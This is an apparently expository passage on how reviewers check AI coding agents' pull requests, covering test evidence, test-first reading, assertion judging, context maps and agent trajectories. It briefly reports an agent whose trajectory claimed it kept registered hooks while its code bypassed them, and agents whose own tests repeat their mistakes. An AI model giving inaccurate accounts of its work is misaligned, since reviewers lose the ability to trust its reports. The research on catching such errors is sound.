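"All tests pass" leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to judge the two rates. Wu and colleagues propose recording five kinds of information about the evidence for a patch. Their framework is for researchers who evaluate repair systems, but it also works as an outline for a pull request's test report. The last column shows what an honest report on the free-shipping change might contain, assuming the agent wrote the tests after the code.

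| Information | What to record | Free-shipping change |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and exposure | Who wrote each test, when, and whether its results guided the agent's revisions | The agent wrote both tests after the code |
| Behaviour covered | Which requirements and inputs the tests check | Orders of 80 and 20 euros, with no 50-euro order and no discounts |
| Source of expected results | The issue, existing behaviour, a reference solution or the agent's own interpretation | The agent's interpretation of the issue |
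| Execution | The code version and environment, and which tests ran, failed, timed out or were skipped | Both tests ran on the final version and passed |
| Disputed results | Who decided what a failure meant, and on what evidence | No failures to explain |

The execution record should also include the new tests' results on the original code. Here the 80-euro test would fail and the 20-euro test would pass, so only the 80-euro test is evidence that the agent added anything.

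The kind of test matters too. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) matches four kinds of work with the evidence each needs. Changed logic inside a module needs a unit test, which checks one piece of code in isolation, and a changed connection between components needs an integration test. Changed system-wide behaviour needs a system test, and a stated requirement needs evidence that the change satisfies it. In the discount example, a unit test that gives `shipping_cost` an invented subtotal can't reveal that the shop calculates subtotals before discounts, but a test that puts a real order with a coupon through the checkout could.

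Dautovi and Wu also built a tool that classifies this evidence automatically, but it isn't reliable enough to replace a reviewer's judgement. Its classifications matched the final human labels in 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the kind of evidence, and the target was 80%. The two human raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.154, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the tool's rules can accept an existing test file because its name resembles that of the changed file, even if none of its tests run the changed logic. The four pairs are more useful as questions a reviewer can ask about a test report than as an automatic score.

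## Reviewing the tests themselves

A test can state what code must do more briefly than the code itself, because the reader doesn't have to follow how the code does it. Some researchers therefore suggest that people read the tests first, or even check tests and similar statements in place of the code. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that where people no longer inspect an agent's code, such statements become their main way of controlling what it does. These statements range from single examples, such as the postage on an 80-euro order, to general rules that must hold for every input.

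In the free-shipping example, someone who read only the tests would see nothing wrong, because neither test covers a flawed case. AI-written tests can also expect the same wrong result that faulty code produces, according to the review *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025). But if a test expected postage on a 50-euro order, a reviewer who compared it with the manager's request could spot the misreading in a single line. Reading tests can therefore reveal mistakes written into them, but missing cases are harder to notice.

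### Tests first or code first

In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) studied the milder proposal of reading the tests before the production code (the program itself). In their online experiment, 92 people, 77 of them with at least two years of professional experience, reviewed one or two human-written changes to a Java game. The two changes contained nine bugs, mostly planted, and five maintainability issues, such as misleading names. For each review, the software randomly showed the tests first, the production code first, or only the production code. Reviewers who had both could switch between them at any time.

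| Shown to the reviewer | Production bugs found | Production maintainability issues found | Test bugs found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% | 7 min 11 s |
| Production code first | 33% | 21% | 17% | 6 min 27 s |
| Production code only | 28% | 18% | – | 5 min 29 s |

People who saw the tests first found more than twice the share of bugs in the tests, but less than half the share of maintainability issues in the production code. Both differences were statistically significant, even after the researchers accounted for review time, experience and which change people reviewed. The differences in production bugs found were not significant.

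In one experiment, reviewers who read the tests first found no more bugs in the production code than reviewers who never saw the tests. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but its results fit better with people looking more closely at whatever they see first than with tests helping them find bugs by showing what the code should do. No group read the tests instead of the code, so the experiment doesn't support doing that either.

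Reviewing the tests first may still be worthwhile. A faulty test can let later mistakes through, and Spadini and colleagues suggest that automatic code analysis might catch some of the maintainability issues that reviewers miss.

Few developers work this way. In the researchers' separate survey of 103 developers, 18% always or almost always started with the tests, and 40% never or almost never did. Many thought the production code mattered more, and some said that tests were often too poor to learn from. One interviewee read the production code first to think of ways it could fail before seeing which cases the author had tested. This seems sensible with an agent's tests too, since a reviewer who sees the agent's cases first may find it harder to think of the missing ones.

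### Comments on tests in GitHub projects

Project records also show that reviewers discuss tests less than production code. *When Testing Meets Code Review*, a 2018 study, examined more than 300,000 reviews from projects on the review platform Gerrit. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated it with six large GitHub projects, including pandas and TensorFlow, in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*. In pull requests that changed both production and test files, 36% of the production files and 27% of the test files received comments, a smaller gap than on Gerrit.

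In about 26% of the pull requests in a study of reading order, the first comment was on a test file. This may partly reflect GitHub's alphabetical file list, which often puts tests after the code. Of 770 sampled comments on tests, 55% suggested improvements to things like naming, layout or coverage, and only 5.5% pointed to a defect in the test.

Sun and colleagues also examined how review comments changed when projects adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service. They describe a sharp pivot towards production code, but the evidence is mixed. Across all six projects, the balance of comments between test and production code did not shift significantly. It did only when the researchers excluded Visual Studio Code, whose reviewers hardly ever commented on tests. Comments on test files became rarer in pandas and Spark, but reviewers there may have read the tests and found nothing to say.

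### How approving a test eliminates programs

People can also judge tests before they see any code. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a tool that asks an AI model for several candidate programs and several tests. It runs every test on every candidate, then asks the user whether a particular test is right. If the user approves the test, TiCoder discards the candidates that fail it, and if the user rejects it, TiCoder discards those that pass.

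Suppose the shop's manager used TiCoder and the model produced four versions of the free-shipping rule. The table shows how each version would do on three proposed tests.

| Candidate ships free when the order is | Test 1: 50-euro order ships free | Test 2: 60-euro order with a 20-euro coupon ships free | Test 3: 80-euro order ships free |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 before discounts | Fail | Pass | Pass |
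| At least 50 before discounts | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| More than 50 after discounts | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| At least 50 after discounts (correct) | Pass | Fail | Pass |

To choose which test to ask about, TiCoder scores each one by dividing the smaller group of candidates, passing or failing, by the larger. Tests 1 and 2 each split the candidates two against two and score 1, the maximum. Test 3 scores 0 because every candidate passes it, and asking about it would eliminate none of them. If the manager approves test 1 and rejects test 2, only the correct program remains.

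If the manager forgets about discounts and approves test 2, TiCoder discards both candidates that take discounts into account, including the correct one. Generating more correct candidates would not help, because every correct program fails a test with a wrong expected result. Rejecting a correct test also eliminates every correct candidate, since they all pass it. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting users skip a test when they are unsure.

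### Fifteen programmers with and without tests

The researchers tried this with 15 programmers, nine of them in academia. Each person completed three short Python tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. In every task, the participant had to identify the one correct program among five candidates. One version showed all five. The other two first asked participants about two tests and removed candidates according to the answers.

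| Version | Mean correctness | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.40 | 328 seconds |
| Say whether each proposed test should pass | 0.84 | 284 seconds |
| Supply the expected output for each test | 0.64 | 254 seconds |

Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Lahiri, who helped develop TiCoder, cites that rise as evidence for this kind of approach, but the 64% result is just as relevant. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the study had so few participants and only three tasks.

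Scores improved partly because the final choice was easier. When participants answered the questions about the tests correctly, three or four programs remained, so a random guess would be right 25% to 33% of the time instead of 20%. Participants could also run the remaining programs on the tests they had just considered. The higher score therefore doesn't mean they became twice as good at finding flaws in a piece of code.

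In the version that asked for outputs, some participants went wrong even with a concrete example. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the answer approved it, but when the assistant hid the answer, half of the participants said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might not have noticed the mistake if the assistant had proposed 3. Participants did reject some wrong tests, such as one that accepted "Hello_world" although the task allowed only lowercase letters, but that mistake is easy to see.

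The faulty programs came from GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model. Current agents rarely fail on functions this short, and their mistakes in larger projects may be harder to capture in a single example. The researchers also tested TiCoder with newer models, including GPT-4-turbo, on two sets of programming problems, but with simulated users who always answered correctly. They describe those results as an upper limit on the benefit with real people.

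### Judging general assertions

An assertion can state a rule that the result must satisfy for every input, whereas a test of one input covers only that case. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge such rules. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an AI-written assertion about its result, and had to decide whether the assertion was correct, assuming that the function was.

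Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, and it was no higher when they judged an assertion correctly. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted accuracy.

The reviewers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, so they were not just guessing. Treating all the answers as one reviewer's gives a d′ of about 0.6, which indicates modest skill at telling the two kinds apart, and a c of about 0.3, which indicates a tendency to accept. With the same skill and no such tendency, they would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly.

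Accuracy differed most between the correct and incorrect assertions for a function that returns the sorted, unique values shared by two lists. With the variables renamed, the incorrect one reads:

```
assert result == sorted([v for v in first
                         if v in second and result.count(v) == 1])
```

Suppose the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1]. The assertion builds its own list by keeping each value from the first list that is also in the second and occurs once in the result. This keeps both 1s and drops the 2. The assertion then compares the correct result, [1], with its own list, [1, 1], and reports an error.

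The part with `count` counts values in the result, which has no duplicates, instead of in the first list, where the duplicates are. It therefore doesn't protect against duplicates, though it appears to. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong. The assertion passes on both examples in the function's description because neither has a repeated value in the first list.

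For the same function, 92% recognised the correct assertion, which requires every returned value to be in both lists and the result to be sorted without duplicates. In the experiment, "correct" meant that an assertion never rejects a right answer. This one would also accept a broken function that always returned an empty list. Lahiri describes almost the same gap in an AI-written specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". Someone who relies on such an assertion instead of the code therefore needs to check that it rejects wrong results as well as accepting right ones.

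### Explanations of the assertions

In Kaufman and Murali's study, plain-language comments did not improve participants' overall accuracy in judging assertions, although the researchers had expected them to help. Each participant judged some assertions with a comment and some without. A comment either matched its assertion exactly or was too strict, too loose or both. Even exact comments gave no significant benefit. An exact comment on a faulty assertion repeats the fault in English, so the reader still has to notice it.

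Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions did the most harm. People were significantly less accurate with these comments than with exact ones. They were also less accurate than with no comment (54% against 63%), although the researchers describe that comparison as anecdotal. Yet they were more confident with the incomplete comments than with none, averaging 4.25 out of 5 against 3.99.

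Ten more programmers judged five assertions each while thinking aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they considered an assertion wrong, they worked through an example that would break it, usually to confirm an existing suspicion. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included 7 of the 11 errors. Trying a specific input, such as a list with a repeated value, may therefore be more useful than rereading the assertion, though the researchers didn't test this.

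Explanations may work better when software has already checked the assertions behind them. *VIVERRA* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) used formal verification to establish which assertions held for AI-written C programs, within limits on how often loops could repeat, and displayed them as plain-language facts. These facts improved people's understanding of the code in a study with 400 completed tasks. This is consistent with the weak results for comments, because readers did not have to judge whether the assertions were true. They would still have to decide whether the code did what was wanted, and the study measured comprehension rather than whether people caught flaws.

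### Why proposed tests helped and assertions misled

Concrete examples may be easier to judge than general rules, which could explain part of the difference between the TiCoder and assertion results. Few people would accept a test that lists the shared values of [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] as [1, 1], yet nine in ten missed the same mistake in a general rule. But the mistakes in TiCoder's tests may just have been more obvious, and neither study presented the same mistake in both forms.

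TiCoder's task also differed from pull request review. Its users chose among programs that behaved differently, with tests selected to tell those programs apart. A pull request reviewer usually has only one program, and the agent has typically made sure that it passes the agent's own tests. Those tests would all score 0 under TiCoder's formula. It is unknown how much of the gain would remain if people used proposed tests to audit a single change.

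Software can look for more informative tests of a code change by trying to generate ones that the change fails. A failing test gives the engineer a specific behaviour to judge. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes this approach in Meta's large internal systems. Engineers there received 41 reports of possible bugs, of which 8 were confirmed as real, and 4 of those would have caused serious failures.

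The evidence favours reading the tests as well as the code in an agent's pull request. A reviewer of the free-shipping change could first use the manager's request to work out the postage on a 50-euro order and on a 60-euro order with a 20-euro coupon, then check whether the tests cover both orders. If the expected postage in a test differs from the reviewer's answer, it is worth rereading the request before asking for a correction, because either the test or the reviewer could be wrong.

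## Showing the code around the change

A reviewer who reads the code and tests carefully can still miss a flaw that depends on a file the pull request doesn't change. Reviewers usually have to find such files themselves. A tool could find some of them, but only if it can identify which parts of the repository matter.

### One diff and three unchanged files

Suppose the shop's manager makes two more requests. Customers who collect an order in person should pay no postage, and parcels that go through customs should cost one and a half times the usual rate. The agent submits this change:

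```
shipping.py
 def shipping_cost(order):
+    if order.is_pickup:
+        return None
+    if order.country in ["CH", "GB", "NO"]:
+        return FLAT_RATE * 1.5
     return FLAT_RATE
```

The code seems to do what the manager asked. It has three flaws, and each is visible only in a file the agent did not change.

| Added code | Unchanged file | Relevant content | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return None` | `checkout.py` | `total = order.price + shipping_cost(order)` | The checkout crashes on collected orders, because Python can't add `None` to a number |
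| `["CH", "GB", "NO"]` | `customs.py` | A function called `needs_customs(country)` | The shop now has two lists of countries to keep up to date |
| `FLAT_RATE * 1.5` | `CONTRIBUTING.md`, the guide for contributors | A rule that all amounts must be whole cents | With a flat rate of 495 cents, the code returns 742.5 |

The crash is the easiest to find because the reviewer knows the name of the changed function, and most code editors can list every place that calls it. The diff doesn't mention `needs_customs` or the rule about cents, so the reviewer has to know or suspect that they exist. The duplicate list is harmless for now, so no test of the shop's current behaviour would fail because of it. It becomes a bug when someone adds a country to one list and forgets the other.

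### What reviewers need to know

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched and interviewed 17 Microsoft employees who reviewed code, then surveyed 873 programmers. Many interviewees said their main difficulty was understanding the change. Survey respondents thought that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Most respondents (91%) said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. Some interviewees admitted that they looked for obvious bugs when reviewing code outside their own area.

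These are impressions rather than counts of defects caught, but they fit the example. Someone who has worked on the checkout may remember that it adds the shipping cost to the price, while a newcomer sees a `None` that looks reasonable.

Reviewers' questions show more specifically what information they lack. *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2018) examined 900 discussions that began with a reviewer's question, from the open-source projects OpenStack, Android and Qt. Reviewers most often asked whether a different solution would work. They also frequently checked that they had understood the change correctly, or asked why it was made.

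Questions about the surrounding code were less common. One reviewer asked when a condition could be false, and the author replied by pointing to a line in another file. A tool that displayed that line could have saved the reviewer the wait for a reply. Others asked whether a piece of code was necessary, for instance because it seemed to duplicate something. The median wait for an answer was under seven hours for almost every kind of question, and about 18% of the discussions got no answer.

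However, questions are an incomplete record of what reviewers need. Some reviewers look things up themselves instead of asking, and others don't realise there is anything to look up, such as a reviewer who has never heard of `needs_customs`.

### Defects spread across the code

The idea of a delocalised defect comes from research on inspecting object-oriented programs, which divide their code into many small, connected units called classes. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000) analysed the defects that people in an experiment found hardest to spot and classed many of them as delocalised.

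In the experiment, 47 computer science students looked for 20 known defects using any method they liked. Nine of the defects were delocalised. On average, 51% of the students found each of these, compared with 76% for each of the other 11. The only two defects that nobody found were delocalised. The two groups of defects also differed in other ways, such as whether they involved missing code, so distance may not explain the whole gap. The gap is consistent with the later finding that people with higher working-memory scores caught more delocalised defects but no more of the others.

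If the problem is that reviewers don't look beyond the code in front of them, one remedy is a review technique that requires it. In a second experiment, the researchers taught such a technique to some of the 64 students taking part. These students started with the classes that depended least on others, followed every reference to outside code, and wrote a short description of what each method (a function belonging to a class) did. When another method relied on one they had already described, they could reuse the description.

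The technique took longer, and students who used it did not find significantly more defects on average than those who read as they liked. Together, however, the students using the technique found every defect, including some that everyone who read freely missed. That could help a team that combines several people's reviews, but it matters less when one person reviews an agent's pull request alone.

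The researchers later compared three reading techniques in *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems*. These were a revised version of the systematic technique, a checklist of common mistakes, and following a typical task, such as cancelling a booking, through the code. The checklist worked best, although the researchers recommended combining the techniques. It is therefore unclear whether following every reference is the best use of a reviewer's time, even for defects that only references can reveal. All the participants were students, and they inspected whole classes instead of diffs.

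### Comments that point outside the change

Reviewers of agents' pull requests sometimes refer to code outside the change. One reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function was already in a file the agent had not touched. To measure how often this happens, Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used a program that picks out names of files, functions and other items in review comments and looks them up in the repository as it was before the change. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories, 6.5% named an existing item outside the change.

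Comments that named an outside item were more common in larger repositories. The odds that a comment did so were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59), which would raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%. In exploratory analyses, most of the rise came between small repositories and those with up to about 3,000 code files. Above that size, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the rise continued.

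A larger repository also contains more names, so a word in a comment is more likely to match one of them by accident. To estimate how often this happened, Farrag looked up the same names in an unrelated repository of similar size, where any match had to be a coincidence. These negative controls matched only 1.1% of the comments. For each tenfold increase in repository size, the measured share rose by 2.46 percentage points and the share of accidental matches by 0.57, leaving a rise of 1.89 points. Adjusting also for the agent, the month and the reviewer's role in the project reduced this rise to 1.11 points.

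The program also makes other mistakes. In a checked sample, about 82% of the references it reported on agents' pull requests were real, and it found about 59% of the real ones. These rates suggest that the true share is closer to 9% than 6.5%. The estimate is rough because the figures for missed references are based on only 21 misses across agents' and people's pull requests. Whether the program misses more references in large repositories is also unknown. When Farrag corrected a simpler version of the analysis for measured errors, the odds ratio fell from 1.56 to 1.22, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.69, so size may make no difference.

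If agents often overlook distant parts of a large project, reviewers should have to point them to code outside the change more often than they do for human authors. The evidence for this is weak. In repositories with both kinds of pull request, the odds ratio was 1.40 for agents' changes and 1.41 for people's. Farrag's planned comparison found a slightly steeper rise for agents, but this disappeared after adjusting for the agent and the month. Some of the "human" pull requests may also contain unmarked AI-written code, which would make the groups overlap. A simpler explanation is that larger projects contain more helpers and conventions for reviewers to mention, whoever wrote the change.

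These figures don't measure how many flaws reviewers caught. A comment can name an outside function in passing, and a request to reuse a helper may not concern a defect. AI judges, whose labels people partly checked, found that 68% of the confirmed references on agents' pull requests directed the author to the item, for example to reuse or update it. More importantly, the study didn't record the helpers, callers and rules that reviewers should have mentioned but didn't, so a project where 3% of comments point outside the change might have careless reviewers or changes that fit the existing code well.

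The references may not reflect special knowledge of the project. Farrag expected the project's owners, members and collaborators to name outside items more often than other reviewers, but found no such difference.

### Listing the code that a change can affect

Change-impact analysis estimates which other parts of a program a change could affect. A common method is to follow the call graph backwards. Starting from `shipping_cost`, a tool would find the checkout, which calls it, and then whatever calls the checkout.

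How well this works depends on how complete the call graph is. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (2018) uses four kinds of call graph, some of which leave out overriding, where a class replaces a method it would otherwise inherit. Suppose the shop had a separate class for express orders, with its own `shipping_cost` method. A simple graph might connect the checkout only to the standard method, and so not show that a change to the express method affects the checkout.

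Even a perfect call graph would lead the reviewer to `checkout.py` but not to the other two files. The problem with the new code is that it doesn't call `needs_customs`, so the graph doesn't link the two, and a written rule isn't part of the graph. The graph also includes every caller, including those the change doesn't break.

Some review tools already display this kind of information. Gyawali and colleagues describe ChangeViz, which adds two bars to GitHub's review page, one showing where methods are defined and the other where they are called. In the example, the second bar could take the reviewer straight to the faulty addition in `checkout.py`. They also describe ReviewVis, which draws classes and methods as a network. Developers found it helpful for medium-sized changes, but the network became harder to read as changes grew.

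It is unclear how often reviewers need unchanged code. Gyawali and colleagues examined selected well-connected pull requests by hand, and every called function they judged necessary was already in the diff. That may not hold for other pull requests. They did not look at unchanged code that calls the changed functions, so they would not have counted the line in `checkout.py`. Establishing that a change to a function is safe also takes more than understanding the function.

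### Maps of the whole project

Other tools give an overview of the program instead of listing individual calls. Sahni, Zhang and colleagues built one such tool, Rasoi, to study how developers check agents' work (*Rasoi*, 2026). It displays a map of a program's main parts and their connections, and after each edit it highlights what the agent added, modified or removed. A developer can start with the whole system and outside services, then zoom in on individual components.

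The coding agent itself produces the map. Following instructions that come with Rasoi, it reads the code and writes a structured description of the program's parts and connections. Rasoi then compares this description with the previous version. If the agent misunderstands the program, its map could contain the same misunderstanding, just as its tests can repeat its mistakes.

Twelve developers used Rasoi on their own projects for a week. One had asked an agent to make an Android service more robust, and noticed from a "−1" on the map that the agent had also removed a warning sound. Another had asked an agent to divide a program into modules, but the map showed no new ones. The developer then ran the code and found that the attempt had broken it.

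These cases show that a map can help people find real problems, including ones that are easy to overlook in a long diff. How often it does so is unknown, because the study had no comparison group and nobody knew how many problems the developers missed. Ten of the twelve developers said Rasoi made them more confident that they understood the program, and two said it increased their trust in the agent. The researchers consider this a good balance, and they may be right, but greater confidence is useful only if people also judge changes more accurately.

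The map was also too coarse for some purposes. One developer who was moving a program between database services wanted to see exactly which functions still used the old one. In the shop, a map might show that the checkout depends on shipping, as it did before the change, without showing that the checkout can't handle `None`.

Vibe-GUIDE, a similar tool, has been tested in a study with a comparison group. Its map divides a program by function, usually into no more than eight modules with plain-language labels. Arrows describe how the modules work together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generates the map from the project's files and updates it after each change. Modules flash while the agent works on them, and those it changed stay highlighted afterwards.

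*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 16 developers to use a coding agent with or without the map. Each made three successive changes to Python-Markdown, a program that converts formatted text into web pages. They then answered questions about the code, with the project still available to look at. An AI model scored the answers without information on who had used the map.

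| Median score | With the map | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had requested, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Relationships between components, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Exact locations in the code, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The first row, the study's main measure, shows almost no difference between the groups, and both scored low. The other two rows overlap with it and suggest that the map helped people see how components were related but left them less familiar with where the code was. With only eight people in each group, either difference could be due to chance. If this trade-off is real, it matters for review, because a reviewer must both know that the checkout uses the shipping cost and read the exact line that does so to catch the checkout crash.

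Participants with the map still left some of the changes it highlighted unchecked. The map showed which modules the agent had just changed on 19 occasions, and on nine of those occasions participants looked into one of the changed modules before making their next request. All eight people with the map admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. Everyone's final code passed the supplied tests, but the researchers did not measure whether the map helped people find flaws that those tests missed.

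### What more context costs

Showing all the code that might be relevant is the simplest way to provide context, but it can make a small change slow to review. If twelve 30-line functions call `shipping_cost`, showing them all would add 360 lines to a four-line change. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would take almost two hours, and only one line reveals the crash. A hurried reviewer might skim the functions and miss that line, or read the first few, find them unaffected and assume the rest are too.

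Some evidence suggests that extra material can get in the way, though it comes from AI models that write code. Farrag cites a benchmark on which models resolved fewer issues as they received more retrieved code. How much extra material hinders human reviewers probably depends on how the tool presents it. In the Vibe-GUIDE study, people with the map reported slightly more mental demand but less effort, and they finished the second and third tasks faster on average, although these differences could be due to chance.

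The studies of Rasoi, Vibe-GUIDE and CG-Diff did not measure how many planted defects people caught with and without the extra context. Earlier research had a similar gap. In *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, Davila and Nunes (2021) examined 139 papers published up to 2019 and found that researchers had mostly evaluated review tools without human participants. Dunsmore and colleagues did count known defects, but they varied how students read the code rather than which parts of it the students saw.

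A direct test could mix flawed changes like the one to `shipping_cost` with correct ones. One group of reviewers would see only the diff, with the repository a click away. A second would also see the one piece of code outside the diff that reveals each flaw, and a third would see that piece among ten irrelevant ones. Correct changes would come with equally plausible code from outside the diff, so that its presence didn't show which changes were flawed. If the second group did much better than the first but the third did not, the main problem would be selecting the right context, not persuading reviewers to read it.

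Until someone runs such a test, tools can reasonably choose context according to what changed. When a function can return a new kind of value, a tool could show just the lines that use the result, instead of every caller in full. For duplicated helpers, Farrag suggests a check that flags new definitions that closely resemble existing ones. He also suggests listing the outside items that reviewers mention most often and adding the useful ones to the agent's instructions. An automatic check is a better way to enforce a rule such as "all amounts must be whole cents", because it would catch the 742.5 even if the reviewer had never read the contributors' guide.

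## Descriptions, work records and AI comments shown beside the diff

Alongside the diff, a reviewer can often read the agent's description of what it did and its trajectory, which records how it did it. Many projects also have a second AI comment on the code. This text can help a reviewer find a flaw or cause them to miss it, as the free-shipping change shows.

| Text beside the diff | Possible content | How it could help | How it could mislead |
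|---|---|---|---|
| Description | "Adds free shipping for large orders" | "Large" is vague, so the reviewer rereads the manager's request | The reviewer assumes that "large" means what the manager meant |
| Trajectory | The agent writes that `subtotal` already includes discounts, but never opens the file that defines it | The reviewer opens that file | The reviewer takes the assumption for a fact |
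| AI comment | A suggestion to replace the number 50 with a named constant | The reviewer looks closely at the line with the boundary mistake | The reviewer asks for the constant and moves on |

A trajectory contains two kinds of evidence. Commands and their output record what happened, while the agent's messages are claims, just like the description.

### Descriptions and code comments

Most research on descriptions concerns pull requests written by people. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects, using data up to 2019, and surveyed 64 developers. The developers valued explanations of the code and its purpose. But a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted was the best predictor of whether a pull request was merged and how much reviewers engaged with it.

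Neither outcome measures whether reviewers caught flaws, and authors who ask for specific feedback may differ from other authors in other ways. Still, having agents make specific requests seems worth trying. A request such as "Please check how this treats discounts" would direct the reviewer of the free-shipping change to the right place. But an agent can only ask about risks it has noticed, so a change without such a request may still have flaws.

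Comments in AI-written code can make programmers more willing to use it. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers attempt a short JavaScript problem, then gave them an AI-written solution with or without comments. Participants could copy any part of it into their own answer. Those who saw comments submitted code more similar to the AI's (p = 0.027), with comments excluded from the comparison. The effect was about the same for more and less expert programmers.

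Every AI solution in the experiment was correct, so using more of the AI's code was not a mistake. The experiment didn't test whether comments make faulty code equally attractive, which would be worrying. Li and colleagues also generated the two versions of each solution with separate prompts, so the code may have differed in more than its comments. Even so, the result fits with the finding that comments on AI-written assertions did not make people better at judging them, so comments can make code easier to accept without helping people see its mistakes.

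### Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code

Some descriptions also disclose that the author used AI. In the experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers, Butler and colleagues added a sentence to each commit message saying whether AI had helped generate the code. Disclosing AI use changed ratings of the author's competence by only −0.03 standard deviations (95% interval −0.13 to 0.06). It had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the number of comments either.

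Participants did rate identical code as less readable and less secure when the author's job title was "Level 1" engineer instead of "Principal". Nearly all participants (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, which may be why they didn't judge others negatively for using it. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company, which Butler and colleagues cite, found that reviewers who had not adopted AI penalized its use.

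The researchers did not report how many of the planted bugs participants found. It is also unclear how many participants noticed the disclosure. The disclosure presented AI as a person's assistant, not as the author of the whole change.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment that measured more directly how a label affects reading. In it, 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw these passages with the label, and others saw them without it.

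Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage but made little difference for very short ones. The typical distance between the places where their eyes stopped did not change. The researchers use this distance to measure thoroughness and conclude that participants spent more time without reading more thoroughly. This conclusion may be too strong, because rereading the same lines also takes longer without making eye movements smaller.

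The label contained a prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole passage. The prompt or the highlighting could also have attracted attention, so the mention of AI may not fully explain the extra time. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure how many of those faults people found, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved detection.

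Fourteen participants used the prompt itself in their reviews, some as a requirement to check the code against and others as documentation. The first use is closer to what a reviewer of the free-shipping change needs, because only someone who knows that the manager asked for "50 euros or more" can spot the boundary mistake. But a prompt can be wrong too. If the developer had typed "over 50 euros" when passing on the manager's request, the code would match the prompt but not the request.

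Twelve participants also said they changed their review criteria when code was labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more looked mainly at style and consistency, while those who trusted it less looked mainly at logic. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers looked more at the tests and less at the code when they believed a machine had written a patch. This would be risky if the agent had also written the tests.

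These experiments, like the one by Singh and colleagues, give little reason to think that an "AI-generated" label alone helps reviewers much. Showing the original request would probably be more useful, because a reviewer can compare the code with it.

### Giving AI reviewers the trajectory

A trajectory contains the request and much more. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether trajectories help AI reviewers in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, and one of their examples shows how they can help.

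The Python library cattrs turns plain data, such as dictionaries, into typed objects. Developers can register a hook, which is their own function for the library to call whenever it builds a certain type of object. A coding agent had to add a mode that keeps the valid parts of the data when other parts can't be converted. The review then went as follows:

1. In its trajectory, the agent wrote that it would build a separate conversion path and that this path would still use registered hooks.
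2. The AI reviewer treated this as a claim to test. It registered a hook that ignores its input and always returns an object containing 999.
3. It gave the old and new functions the same input, the text "1".
4. The old function returned an object containing 999, as it should. The new one returned an object containing 1, so it had bypassed the hook.

Converting the text "1" to the number 1 looks correct, so someone who tried the new function without a hook would have seen nothing wrong. The agent's false message helped only because the reviewer tested it. A reader who believed the message would have had less reason to check hooks.

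In the main experiment, three coding agents each completed 113 tasks, producing 339 implementations. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each implementation with the task's official solution and wrote a total of 882 comments on the problems this revealed. The same model then reviewed the code through two tools without seeing the official solutions, and no human reviewers took part. Recall here means the share of the 882 reference comments that the reviewer also raised, averaged over the six combinations of coding agent and reviewing tool.

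| Available to the AI reviewer, besides the diff and repository | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.03% |
| Full trajectory | 25.87% |
| Full trajectory, consulted after a first look at the code | 27.08% |
| Full trajectory, from which the reviewer first picks useful evidence | 27.83% |
| Only the request and the agent's messages | 29.03% |
| Evidence-linked map | 30.35% |

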